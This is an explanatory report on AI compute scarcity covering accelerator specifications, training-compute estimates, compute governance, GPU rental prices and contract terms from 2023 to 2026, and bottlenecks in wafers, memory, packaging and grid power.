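# Compute scarcity and who can train frontier AI models

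## AI chips, training runs and compute governance

In AI, "compute" means computing power, both the chips that train and run models and the arithmetic those chips perform. It is one of the largest costs of a leading AI company, and since 2023 the best chips have been hard to obtain. Governments also regulate and fund compute. The United States limits which AI chips companies may sell to China, several countries pay for public computing centres that academics can use, and some laws impose duties once a model's training exceeds a set amount of arithmetic. Each of these policies depends on assumptions about how scarce the chips are and how much arithmetic they do.

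### What an AI chip does

A neural network is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and running one consists mostly of multiplication and addition. Most of the multiplications do not depend on one another, so a chip with many small arithmetic units, called an accelerator, can do many of them at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few at a time. The most common accelerator is the GPU (graphics processing unit), which engineers first designed for drawing images and AI researchers adopted for training around 2010–2012. Google designs its own accelerator, the TPU.

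A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or one multiplication. FLOP measures an amount of work, and FLOP/s measures how fast a chip does it.

Most discussions of scarcity start with NVIDIA's H100 GPU, which was announced in March 2022 and launched that September (NVIDIA, 2022). NVIDIA lists it as having 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM, stacked memory beside the processor). The chip exchanges data with that memory at 3.35 terabytes per second and with neighbouring GPUs at 900 gigabytes per second, and it draws up to 700 watts.

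NVIDIA rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. It explains in a datasheet footnote that this figure assumes "sparsity" and that the speed without it is half as high. Sparsity lets the chip skip multiplications by zero in networks whose zeros fall in a suitable pattern. Ordinary training doesn't produce that pattern, so the relevant figure is the "dense" rate of about 989 trillion FLOP/s. Lockwood, in *Peak FLOPS*, calculates this rate by multiplying the chip's 528 arithmetic blocks by 1,024 operations per clock tick and 1.83 billion ticks a second. Comparing a chip's actual output with the larger figure makes the chip seem half as busy as it is.

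Companies own a mixture of chips, so analysts convert them to a single unit, the H100-equivalent. The research group Epoch AI uses this unit in *AI Chip Owners*, its public estimates of who holds the world's AI chips. For each type of chip, it divides the peak dense speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The A100, the H100's predecessor, counts as a little under a third of one. The unit measures only peak arithmetic speed, so chips with the same rating can differ a good deal in memory and in the speed of their links to other chips. In a large training run, those differences can matter as much as arithmetic speed.

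### How much arithmetic a training run takes

A language model learns from text that software has cut into tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token, the computer runs the model forward to get a prediction, compares the prediction with the real text, and then works backward through the model to find how each parameter should change. The forward pass takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass takes about twice as much. That gives a rule of thumb:

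training compute (in FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The rule applies to "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token, and for those, only the parameters in use count.

Training a small model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text takes 6 × 1 billion × 20 billion, or 1.2 × 10²⁰, FLOP. One H100 running at its full dense rate would finish in about 34 hours, though a real run would take longer because none reaches the full rate. A model 100 times larger, trained on 100 times as much text, needs 10,000 times as much compute, which would take the same chip 38 years at that rate.

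Frontier models, the most capable of their time, need even more compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) reports that no publicly known model had used more than 10²⁶ FLOP by February 2024. A run of that size would occupy one H100 for about 3,200 years. Amazon's cloud business had by then announced a machine with 20,000 H100s, which could in principle complete the run in two months.

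### Why the chips must share a network

That last calculation assumes that 20,000 chips can work as a single machine, which is hard to arrange. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes in 16-bit form, more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100, and training needs several times more memory for the corrections and running averages that go with each parameter. Engineers therefore split the model over many chips, which have to exchange intermediate results throughout the calculation. They also run several copies of the model at once, each on a different batch of text. The copies then pool their corrections and update their parameters together. Every chip has to wait for this update before starting the next step, so one slow connection delays them all.

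Training runs need a cluster, meaning many accelerators on a network fast enough for them to share a job. The H100's direct link to other GPUs is about seven times as fast as the standard connection inside a server, and NVIDIA designed a version of this link that joins up to 256 chips. Larger clusters add another network. Ten thousand H100s spread over fifty sites have the same rated speed as ten thousand in one building, but with the methods in common use they would take much longer to complete the same training run.

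Much AI work other than frontier training does not require thousands of linked chips. A model needs far less memory to run than to train, and each copy can answer users without exchanging data with the others. NVIDIA sells a linked pair of H100s, with 188 gigabytes of memory between them, for running models of up to 70 billion parameters. For small jobs, an operator can divide a single H100 into as many as seven parts. A university group that wants to adapt an existing model may need one server with eight chips, and it makes little difference whether that server stands alone or among thousands.

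### What developers use the chips for, and whose chips they are

The long training run that produces a model accounts for only part of a developer's chip use. Researchers also use chips for experiments, mostly smaller training runs that test an idea before anyone commits the main cluster to it. Once the model is finished, the company uses chips for inference, running the model to answer users. Producing one token takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter, a third of the compute needed to train on one, but a popular model keeps producing tokens for as long as people use it.

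It is uncertain how much of the total goes to each use. Sastry and colleagues judged that most AI compute went to inference. They cited Google's estimate that inference used 60 per cent of its machine-learning energy in 2019–2021, and figures of 80 to 90 per cent from NVIDIA and 90 per cent from Amazon's cloud business. All three figures predate ChatGPT, and Epoch AI gives no current split. The same H100 can do any of this work, so when a company's products become popular, it has to find more chips or take some from its researchers.

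Several kinds of company are involved in making and using AI chips. A chip designer, such as NVIDIA, designs and sells chips but has other companies manufacture them. A foundry, above all TSMC in Taiwan, makes chips to its customers' designs. The hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres, are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and, in some counts, Oracle. A neocloud, such as CoreWeave, mainly rents out accelerators. An AI developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the models.

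One company can fill several of these roles. Google designs chips, owns data centres, rents out capacity and trains its own models. Epoch AI estimates that the hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Microsoft also rents some chips from neoclouds and rents them out to its own customers. A list of chip owners is therefore a poor guide to who can train a frontier model, and Epoch AI warns that its estimates cover who owns chips, not who uses them.

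### Compute governance

Compute governance is policy on who may have AI chips, who must report them, and what their holders may do with them. Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, wrote the most detailed case for it. They argue that compute is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI development (data, algorithms and skilled people) because it has four properties that those inputs mostly lack.

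The paper calls the first property detectability. A cluster of tens of thousands of chips draws tens of megawatts and fills a building that shows up in satellite images. But finding the building does not reveal what runs inside it, and most large data centres hold mainly ordinary servers, so a government depends on the owner's reports for the rest. The paper acknowledges that compute would become harder to detect if developers learned to spread one training run over many sites.

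Compute is also excludable, meaning that its holder can withhold it from others. A chip is a physical object with a finite speed, and whoever has it can disconnect a user. Published data and algorithms cannot be controlled this way because anyone can copy them. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method and failed.

The third property, quantifiability, means that an inspector can count chips and look up their specifications, which nobody can do with a research team's talent. Idle capacity complicates this claim more than the claims about the other properties, because a chip in storage has the same rated speed as one in use. To learn how much useful computation an owner gets from its chips, a regulator also needs to know a good deal about how the owner runs them.

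Finally, the supply chain is concentrated. TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC relies on to print those chips. NVIDIA's share of data-centre GPU design was above 90 per cent when the paper appeared. A government that can influence a few firms can affect the whole market. The authors note that these shares may change.

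From these properties they derive three things compute could help governments do. *Visibility* is knowing who is developing advanced AI and on what scale, for example by making cloud companies report very large training jobs. *Allocation* is changing who gets to build what, for example by paying for academics' access to chips. *Enforcement* is making developers follow rules, by cutting off compute to a developer that breaks them or, more speculatively, by building chips that cannot join large clusters without permission. The authors disagree about which of these measures would be desirable.

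Governments regulate the use of finished products in most industries, but Sastry and colleagues argue that AI is easier to control during training. A finished model is a file that thieves can copy or its owner can publish, and running a copy takes too few chips to be noticed. To train a model, a developer has to gather a lot of conspicuous hardware in one place. This argument seems right for the largest models. It is weaker for small specialised models that could do serious harm, and it weakens further as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Sastry and colleagues accept both points. They add that control over compute could itself concentrate power or expose private and commercial information.

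### Scarce and idle at the same time

Sastry and colleagues wrote that the compute used to train notable AI models had doubled about every six months since 2010, while the computing speed that a dollar buys had doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by spending more and building larger clusters. As a result, they wrote, companies with budgets in the billions were waiting months or years to have large orders filled.

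Prices suggest that supply was still tight in 2026. TechRadar's *5% utilization is a math fail* reports that in January Amazon raised its charge for reserving H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory, by 15 per cent and cited supply and demand. The same article also reports average GPU utilisation of 5 per cent, which seems to contradict the price rise. That figure comes from Cast AI, which sells software for cutting cloud costs and measured tens of thousands of customer clusters on the three big clouds. Cast AI gains from a low number, and its sample probably contains few frontier training runs, so the figure should not be generalised to the whole industry.

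Singh (2026), in *What are dark GPUs*, relays a Business Insider account, based on internal emails, that some of Amazon's new NVIDIA systems went into warehouses because the data centres did not yet have the electricity to run them. According to that account, Amazon expected about $5 billion worth of new systems in August 2026 and some $3 billion worth in each month after that. In City AM's *Half of AI’s most expensive chips are sitting idle, says tech expert*, an executive at Ciena, which sells network equipment, claims that GPUs spend half their time waiting for data even in highly optimised data centres.

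All three reports describe idle chips, but in different states. Amazon's had no power, those Ciena's executive described were in the middle of a job, and those in Cast AI's report were switched on and paid for but had very little to do. Cast AI attributes this low use partly to the shortage, because customers who expect a long wait for chips hold on to more than they need, which leaves fewer for everyone else.

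## What counts as a shortage: prices, queues and contract terms

People in the AI industry use "shortage" for three different situations. In the first, chips are expensive but available to anyone who pays the price, which economists would not call a shortage. Rising prices are enough to show this, as long as new customers can rent at those prices.

In a true shortage, sellers turn away customers who are willing to pay the going price. This can last only while something stops the price from rising enough to make the excess customers give up. Price data are poor evidence of a shortage because customers who are turned away make no purchase to record. Waiting lists, sold-out notices and providers' replies to people who ask for capacity are better evidence.

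Sellers without enough chips for every customer have to choose which customers to supply, and they are rationing if they choose by anything other than the highest bid. They may favour customers who sign longer contracts, pay in advance, have good credit or come from a particular country. Contract terms are therefore better evidence of rationing than prices are. Rationing is hard to separate from a high price, because paying in advance is also a cost, but that cost is much harder for a small company to bear than for a large one.

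A grant for computing time helps a university that faces a high price but does little for one that providers refuse to serve.

### H100 rents from 2023 to 2026

Much of what outsiders know about H100 rental prices comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres. In *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the firm made public its index of one-year H100 contract prices, which it had tracked for paying clients since 2023.

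In 2023 and 2024 there were both queues and high prices. Sastry and colleagues described waits of months or years for large orders, and SemiAnalysis recalls that server makers used the tight supply to raise their margins. By October 2024, neoclouds had plenty of chips and were competing to keep them rented before the next generation arrived. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) put H100 price cuts first in its list of topics. Rent on one-year contracts reached a low of $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025.

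The rent then rose quickly from its low of $1.70, passing $2 by late January 2026 and reaching $2.35 by March, an increase of 38 per cent. An October 2026 Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times carried as *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, cites SemiAnalysis for a 60 per cent rise over the year. If that rise is measured from the low, the rent would be about $2.72, and roughly two thirds of the increase would have happened by March.

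### Why an old chip became dearer

Most observers had expected the opposite, because NVIDIA's next generation of chips, Blackwell, does the same computation at a much lower cost than the H100's generation, Hopper. If a new chip is available, does three times the work of an H100 and rents for $6 an hour, an informed customer would pay no more than $2 an hour for an H100.

New Blackwell capacity was mostly unavailable in early 2026. SemiAnalysis reported that new installations would not be ready until June or July, and that customers had already booked all capacity due online before August or September. Part of the delay came from a jump in memory prices, which made servers so expensive that some operators postponed or abandoned their plans. A company that needed chips in March could rent H100s or wait several months, and many were willing to pay more than $2 an hour for an H100 to avoid the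 wait.

Demand was also growing. SemiAnalysis points to image and video generation, to models that anyone can download and run, and above all to agents, programs in which a model works through a long task and produces far more tokens than in a chat. SemiAnalysis also says that H100s can still give the best value for training, while very large models are best run for users on GB300 systems, which link 72 Blackwell GPUs in a rack.

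Few H100s came back onto the market, because AI labs renewed the leases on their old clusters even while they waited for new ones. SemiAnalysis knew of customers who renewed at the same rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, and of some contracts that now run through 2028. By November 2026, Colette Kress, NVIDIA's interim chief executive, was telling investors that customers paid up to twice the original rate to renew multi-year Hopper rentals, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026).

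Rents for other chips rose more than for the H100. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, using data from the price tracker Ornn, calculated that rents rose 35 per cent for the H100, 120 per cent for the B200 (a Blackwell chip) and 160 per cent for the H200 between January and October 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that even the six-year-old A100 cost more than at the start of the year. The H200 has the same rated speed as the H100, so its larger memory probably explains the difference. The H100 index therefore somewhat understates the year's price rises, and two chips that count equally in H100-equivalents can have very different rents.

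### Listings, surveys and transactions

An hour on an H100 has no single published market price. Analysts estimate it from advertised prices, surveys or completed rentals, and their estimates can differ by more than the price changes in a year.

Advertised prices are the easiest to collect. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) compiles them monthly from 52 providers. In May 2026 it showed that on-demand rates, for chips rented hourly without a commitment, had roughly doubled over a year for the newest GPUs but stayed in a narrow band for the H100, H200 and A100. But SemiAnalysis' one-year contract price for the H100 had risen by nearly 40 per cent in less than six months during the same year.

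Much of the disagreement comes from how providers set on-demand prices. They keep a rate fixed until nearly all of their chips are rented or too many are unrented. Advertised prices therefore stay flat for long periods and then jump, usually after contract prices have moved. A sold-out provider may also keep advertising a price at which nobody can rent. Sarı finds that hyperscalers list the same GPU at three to six times the lowest neocloud price, so the average also depends heavily on which providers are sampled.

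Most compute is rented under private contracts of six months or more, which advertised prices don't cover. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 neoclouds, buyers and sellers each month about contracts of a given length, and uses the middle half of the answers. Its range for the H100 in March 2026 is $2.00 to $2.70, presumably for one-year contracts, since the midpoint is $2.35. If so, one customer could easily have paid a third more than another for the same chip in the same month.

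SemiAnalysis checks its survey against transactions, including a few it arranged itself, and spends "a good amount of time" helping AI labs find chips to rent. This work gives the firm access to prices that outsiders never see, but it also makes SemiAnalysis a participant in the market it measures. Customers who fear a shortage have more reason to use an intermediary. Its numbers are still among the best available, though its more colourful remarks, such as a comparison between renting a cluster and buying drugs, deserve less weight.

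An index of completed rentals excludes asking prices that nobody pays. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports one such index alongside a series of advertised rates. The transaction index stood at $2.74 an hour on 16 October 2026, while the median advertised rate for that week was $3.53, or 29 per cent higher. The transaction index covers only neoclouds and gives more weight to large rentals, which often come at a discount. The advertised series uses 36 listings from 34 providers, so a tiny provider counts as much as a large one. EconoTimes warns against comparing the two figures directly. Both can be accurate, because a customer who walks in without a contract is buying something different from a customer who rents thousands of chips.

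More measures are being introduced. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an hourly index that combines cloud and marketplace prices with contract surveys. S&P Global Energy, whose Platts service publishes reference prices for power and natural gas, has begun daily assessments for four NVIDIA chips in the United States. These cover on-demand rentals and interruptible ones, which the provider can take back, so they also exclude multi-year contracts.

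Even a perfectly accurate price per GPU-hour would not give the cost of finishing a job, which also depends on how long the job takes. In a hypothetical example from the Italian site tradingcenter.it, a company rents 100 GPUs for 100 hours at $4 per GPU-hour, for a total of $40,000. If the rate falls by 10 per cent but the job takes 120 hours, perhaps because of a slower network, the bill rises to $43,200.

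### Queues and contract terms

By early 2026, customers who wanted chips soon and without a long commitment faced a true shortage. SemiAnalysis found on-demand capacity sold out for every type of GPU. When it looked for 64 H100s or H200s (only eight servers), half of the providers it asked were completely sold out. Customers who already had on-demand chips kept them despite price increases, and some sublet parts of their clusters. Providers rarely change their on-demand rates, so when demand surges, capacity sells out before prices rise.

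Providers also became choosier about customers. CoreWeave raised its prices by more than 20 per cent towards the end of 2025 and began to require three-year contracts from smaller customers, who could previously sign for one year, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* (2026). Some large neoclouds stopped renting out single servers. The Wall Street Journal found that cloud providers now demand multi-year contracts with upfront payments often as high as 30 per cent, and sometimes ask startups for a guarantor.

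These terms can shut out a customer who is willing to pay the hourly price. A research group that needs 64 H100s for two months would pay about $220,000 at $2.35 an hour. If the provider insists on three years at the same rate, the group has to commit to almost $4 million, with nearly $1.2 million due upfront if the provider requires 30 per cent. An index of hourly rents would not reflect this larger commitment. One startup at the investment firm Y Combinator faced roughly this problem in 2025, when it wanted 120 GPUs for two months and could not find a suitable contract.

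Some providers charge short-term customers more, but neoclouds buy their chips with borrowed money, which makes long contracts attractive. SemiAnalysis explains that a neocloud with a five-year contract can borrow on good terms over the same five years and is protected from changes in rental prices. One large contract is also easier to negotiate than dozens of small ones. A safe long-term customer may therefore be worth more to a neocloud than one who offers a higher hourly rate for a few months. Hyperscalers sometimes rent a neocloud's whole cluster and sublet it to an AI lab, which lets the neocloud borrow on the strength of the hyperscaler's credit.

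NVIDIA may also be selecting customers by nationality. The Chinese technology site IT之家 relays a Financial Times report that NVIDIA's sales staff have orally told cloud partners to provide at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese customers under future contracts.

Some of the demand in these queues is precautionary. The Wall Street Journal reports that companies contract for more capacity than they need because they cannot be sure of getting it later, much as Cast AI found among ordinary cloud customers. A long queue is good evidence that buyers are being turned away, but it overstates how much computing they would use if they could reliably rent it on demand.

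### Products cut to free chips

AI developers that cannot get enough chips have to ration the ones they have. The Decoder, citing another Wall Street Journal report, describes several cases from the spring of 2026. OpenAI announced it would close Sora, its video generator, partly to move computing power to coding and business products. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the company was making difficult decisions about which projects to shelve because it lacked resources. Use of OpenAI's models through its paid API had grown from 6 billion to 15 billion tokens a minute between October 2025 and the end of March 2026.

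Dropping Sora suggests a shortage, though companies drop products for several reasons and may find a lack of chips easier to admit than others. Limits on paying customers are more direct evidence. GitHub introduced new caps on its coding assistant, Copilot, on 10 April, citing rapid growth and intensive use. Windsurf, another coding tool, set daily and weekly quotas. Anthropic adjusted its session limits and temporarily doubled the allowance at off-peak hours to spread the load. Anthropic's programming interface worked 98.95 per cent of the time in the 90 days to 8 April, which means it was down for nearly 23 hours. The usual cloud standard of 99.99 per cent would allow about 13 minutes.

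A developer could also respond by raising its prices until some users left. According to The Decoder, this is risky for companies competing for users. So a shortage can persist for users even when the developer could rent more chips at a high enough price.

Managers at large companies often allocate chips without a price, and a company that owns many chips can still have researchers who can't get any. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the company's formal allocation process to favour projects he thinks are important. Noam Shazeer, a researcher whose return had cost Google $2.7 billion, told one of his teams that the company had cut the team's chip allocation in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI shortly afterwards.

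### The price split of November 2026

In late 2026 some rents fell while others, by several accounts, kept rising. On 17 November Kress told investors that rents for the B300, an improved Blackwell chip, had risen more than 60 per cent since its introduction. IT之家 reports that she also said the computing capacity NVIDIA supplies to hyperscalers and neoclouds was fully used.

Eight days later SemiAnalysis told its clients that Elon Musk's SpaceX, which develops the Grok models and rents out chips, had cut its rates for small Blackwell clusters. The price fell from $15–$15.50 per GPU-hour to $10–$12 (Sen, *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*). On 20 October Musk had told investors that SpaceX was being "hounded relentlessly by every hyperscaler" for more capacity (Waters 2026, *The Pump Before the Dump*).

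On 4 December SemiAnalysis reported that contract rents for the B300 and GB300 had fallen 10 per cent during November, the first monthly fall on record for many of these contracts. Musk replied that the average was misleading because large clusters with good networks were becoming much more expensive, while prices were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs whose users did not need a fast network. He had made the same distinction a week earlier, as EconoTimes reported in *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026).

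These statements conflict less than they seem to. A rent that rises from $100 to $160 and then drops by 10 per cent is still $144, so both NVIDIA's figure and SemiAnalysis' can be right. NVIDIA was also presenting results for a quarter that ended on 25 October, before rents fell. The Vietnamese site CafeF reports in *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) that SpaceX's price cut applied to short-term offers for small clusters, not to long contracts. Analysts at New Street Research think SpaceX was bringing small customers closer to the rates that Anthropic and Google already paid. Even the reduced price was more than twice the $4.08 that Ornn recorded for a Blackwell chip in April.

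NVIDIA's claim of full use is weak evidence on its own, because the company makes it in both weak and strong markets. In November 2025, a month after one-year H100 rents reached their lowest point, it also told investors that the clouds were "sold out" and that its installed GPUs, old and new, were "fully utilized" (*NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, 2025). NVIDIA also has a direct interest in rents. Fortune (2026) reports that the company guarantees payment for part of some neoclouds' capacity and takes a share of their rental revenue above the guaranteed amount.

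SemiAnalysis attributes the November fall to new supply. *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, reports the firm's explanation. For most of 2026 the market for contracts under three years barely functioned, because nearly all new chips went into five-year deals. With so few transactions, the recorded prices meant little. Late in the year, more capacity became available for shorter contracts. NVIDIA and its partners were bringing more than 600 megawatts online, mostly for contracts of one to three years, and new US export rules had left about 300 more megawatts without its foreign tenants. Buyers could now negotiate prices. If this account is right, part of the market moved from a true shortage to high prices at which customers could get chips.

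But there is also some evidence of weaker demand. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* summarises the details, including one executive's claim that multi-year rents for some of NVIDIA's most advanced chips had fallen by 30 to 40 per cent within weeks. The head of Featherless AI said he had just agreed Blackwell leases at up to 20 per cent below October's average. At an event for trading GPU contracts, 59 per cent of participants wanted to sell and 23 per cent to buy, although people with unwanted contracts had the most reason to attend.

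*周末鬼故事多一則？*, an article on the Taiwanese newspaper site 聯合新聞網, relays reports that AI companies were reselling rented capacity they did not need. It also cites TechCrunch's observation that the main price indices had stayed fairly stable, which would suggest that chips were misallocated rather than that demand was weak. However, those indices mostly cover neoclouds. The article also mentions OpenRouter and Ramp data showing that total spending on AI had stalled because use had not grown enough to make up for cheaper tokens. Kress put the fall in token prices since May at nearly 60 per cent, which means customers have to use about two and a half times as many tokens to keep spending level.

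### Which prices matter for training

The price that matters for frontier training is the price of a large block of chips on a fast network. SemiAnalysis says that AI labs dominate the market for four- and five-year contracts, where a typical deal covers 50 to 100 megawatts, or about 24,000 to 48,000 GB300 GPUs. The labs often specify the network and storage themselves. Prices are negotiated privately, and SemiAnalysis shares its figures for those contract lengths only with institutional subscribers. The public one-year H100 index mainly reflects what smaller labs and other AI companies pay. It doesn't give the cost of a frontier training cluster, but it is still a useful sign of how tight the whole market is, because large labs turn to shorter contracts when their own clusters are late.

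Musk's remarks are the main public evidence that prices in that segment were rising in November, but he rents out large clusters himself. SemiAnalysis reports that buyers could by then bargain over a block of 20,000 GB300s, which counts against his claim because the block is four times the size at which he says prices start to rise. Those chips would not be available until February 2027, though, so part of the disagreement may be about delivery dates. Musk also publicly sought GB300s that were already running, to use for Grok's inference, so that SpaceX could use all the unrented capacity at Colossus 2, its largest data centre, for training. If other developers can also move inference this way, cheaper small clusters will free some large ones for training.

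## Why the supply of AI chips grows slowly

The rent on an H100 rose by more than a third in the five months to March 2026, giving sellers a strong reason to offer more chips. They are trying, but much of the capacity they began paying for in 2026 won't produce anything until 2028. Several companies must contribute before anyone can use an accelerator, and they depend on factories and power lines that take years to build.

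The supply of AI chips grows slowly only in comparison with demand. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in the same year, and Anthropic's probably grew even faster.

### From wafer to running server

An accelerator begins as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon on which TSMC prints dozens of processors. The H100 uses a process from the family TSMC calls 5-nanometre (N5), and newer designs use the 3-nanometre process (N3). SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking memory chips on top of one another. TSMC then mounts the processor and several HBM stacks side by side on a base with very fine wiring, a step called advanced packaging.

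Server makers then combine the packaged chips with ordinary processors and memory, network equipment and cooling. NVIDIA's 72-GPU GB300 rack also holds 36 CPUs, needs liquid cooling and draws up to 142 kilowatts, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On*. A data centre with floor space for a rack may therefore lack the power or cooling to run it. The last step is to secure a grid connection large enough for the whole site.

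| Step | Who does it | Time to add capacity | When it was the tightest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | TSMC | 2–3 years to build a factory, 1–2 more to reach full output | 2026 |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Years for a new factory, less to convert existing lines | From 2024; ordinary memory followed in 2025–2026 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with Intel as a rival | About a year to double existing capacity | 2023, and again in mid-2026 |
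| Server assembly and installation | Server makers and cloud companies | Weeks to about three months to install a delivered system | Not the main limit so far |
| Data-centre building | Hyperscalers, neoclouds and their contractors | 2–3 years for some large projects | 2025–2026, at some sites |
| Grid connection | Electricity companies | Several years at some sites | 2025–2026, at some sites |

Companies can work on many of these steps at once, so the total wait depends mostly on the slowest step. For example, a cloud company can put up a building while TSMC makes the wafers.

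### Why money spent on the wrong step adds nothing

Suppose each working accelerator needs one processor, one set of HBM, one packaging slot and one powered place in a data centre. If the industry can supply 100,000 processors, 80,000 sets of HBM, 60,000 packaging slots and 90,000 powered places in a month, it can put only 60,000 accelerators to work, because the scarcest input limits output.

If TSMC spends billions to make 120,000 processors a month, output stays at 60,000 accelerators because packaging is the limit. If it raises packaging capacity to 100,000 instead, output rises to 80,000, where memory becomes the limit. Memory makers can then expand to 110,000 sets a month, which raises output to 100,000 accelerators, but data centres have power for only 90,000, so the other 10,000 go into storage.

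Companies have more options than the example allows. They can keep old chips running longer, buy packaging from other suppliers or move production lines from one product to another. Newer chips also do more arithmetic for the same wafer area and power, so computing capacity can grow faster than the number of chips.

The company that controls the scarcest input can charge the most for it. In July 2026 C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, joked to investors that he was jealous of a memory company's 86 per cent gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs. TSMC's own gross margin was 67.7 per cent in the second quarter (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

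### How the bottleneck moved

Packaging was the main bottleneck in 2023, and TSMC responded by expanding it quickly. The consultancy Deloitte projected that capacity would double from about 35,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 70,000 by the end of 2025, according to longyield's blog post *tsmc at the center of the ai boom*. But packages keep getting larger, so doubling the number of wafers does not double the number of accelerators. Engineers measure packages in reticles, where one reticle is the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. If a typical package grows from three reticles to five, twice as many wafers yield only about 20 per cent more packages.

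Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers* reports that TSMC was making packages the size of five reticles by October 2026 and planned to reach nine and then fourteen. The increase in package size probably helps explain why packaging became a bottleneck again. TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, said in July that packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth, and he welcomed Intel's competing method, EMIB-T, because TSMC could sell more wafers if someone else packaged some of them.

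Memory became scarce as AI companies ordered more high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM takes up more wafer capacity per gigabyte than ordinary memory, so a manufacturer that switches a production line to HBM loses more ordinary memory than it gains in HBM. Prices of DRAM, the main type of working memory, reportedly rose by 172 per cent during 2025. AI servers also need ordinary memory, so a switch that eases the HBM shortage can still delay them by causing a shortage of ordinary memory.

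By early 2026 several large customers said that processor wafers were the main constraint. Cloud companies, which normally buy from chip designers, were asking TSMC directly for capacity. TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, had asked one of them about electricity, and it replied that it had started planning its power supply five or six years earlier and that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). This answer is weak evidence that power was plentiful, because a cloud company that wants more chips has good reason to reassure its supplier about power.

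TSMC doesn't usually add capacity to a process once it has reached its planned size, but it made an exception for N3. It announced three more N3 factories in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The one in Taiwan should start volume production in the first half of 2027, the one in Arizona in the second half, and the one in Japan in 2028. Until then, TSMC has to get more out of its existing factories, partly by converting N5 equipment to N3, which takes capacity away from older designs.

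The wafer and memory shortages are also connected, because TSMC uses N3 to make some base dies, the chips at the bottom of HBM stacks that control the layers above. Agents have increased demand for ordinary processors too, and many of these use TSMC's advanced processes. TSMC says it works with customers to balance wafers among the different kinds of chip. Data centres also need many power-management chips, which manufacturers make on decades-old processes, and Wei said in July that these were scarce too. Some of the machines that test finished chips were also in short supply.

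In October 2026, speakers from NVIDIA and Vertiv, which sells power and cooling equipment, said at an industry event that the grid connection had replaced chips as the main limit. Some data centres were waiting several years for their full power supply, according to TechRadar's *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed*. Rod Evans, an NVIDIA vice president, said that a customer who signs a contract for 100 megawatts gets 93 "with a bit of luck". NVIDIA estimates that cooling and power conversion then use about a fifth of the power a site draws. Paul Ryan of Vertiv said that some places have either power or a permit, but not both.

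Infobae's *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (2026) reports that the investment bank Morgan Stanley expects US data centres to be 32 gigawatts short of power through 2028. If a fifth of that power went to cooling and conversion, the rest could run about 180,000 GB300 racks at full draw, or 13 million GPUs. The forecast covers only the US, and operators will probably avoid part of the shortfall by building their own generators or moving projects elsewhere.

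TSMC's customers blamed a shortage of wafers while NVIDIA blamed limited grid power, and both could be right. A company can ship chips anywhere in a few days, but it can't move a grid connection. One company can therefore have chips without the power to run them while another has a powered building without chips. If they can't trade, the first company's chips and the second's power both go unused, so some accelerators sit idle during a shortage.

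### Why suppliers hesitate to build

In January 2026, TSMC planned to invest $52–56 billion that year, and by July it had raised the figure to $60–64 billion. It had spent $101 billion in the previous three years combined. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in January that the 2026 investment would add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027. TSMC expected most of the effect in 2028 and 2029. Part of the later increase covered higher equipment prices, so spending rose faster than capacity.

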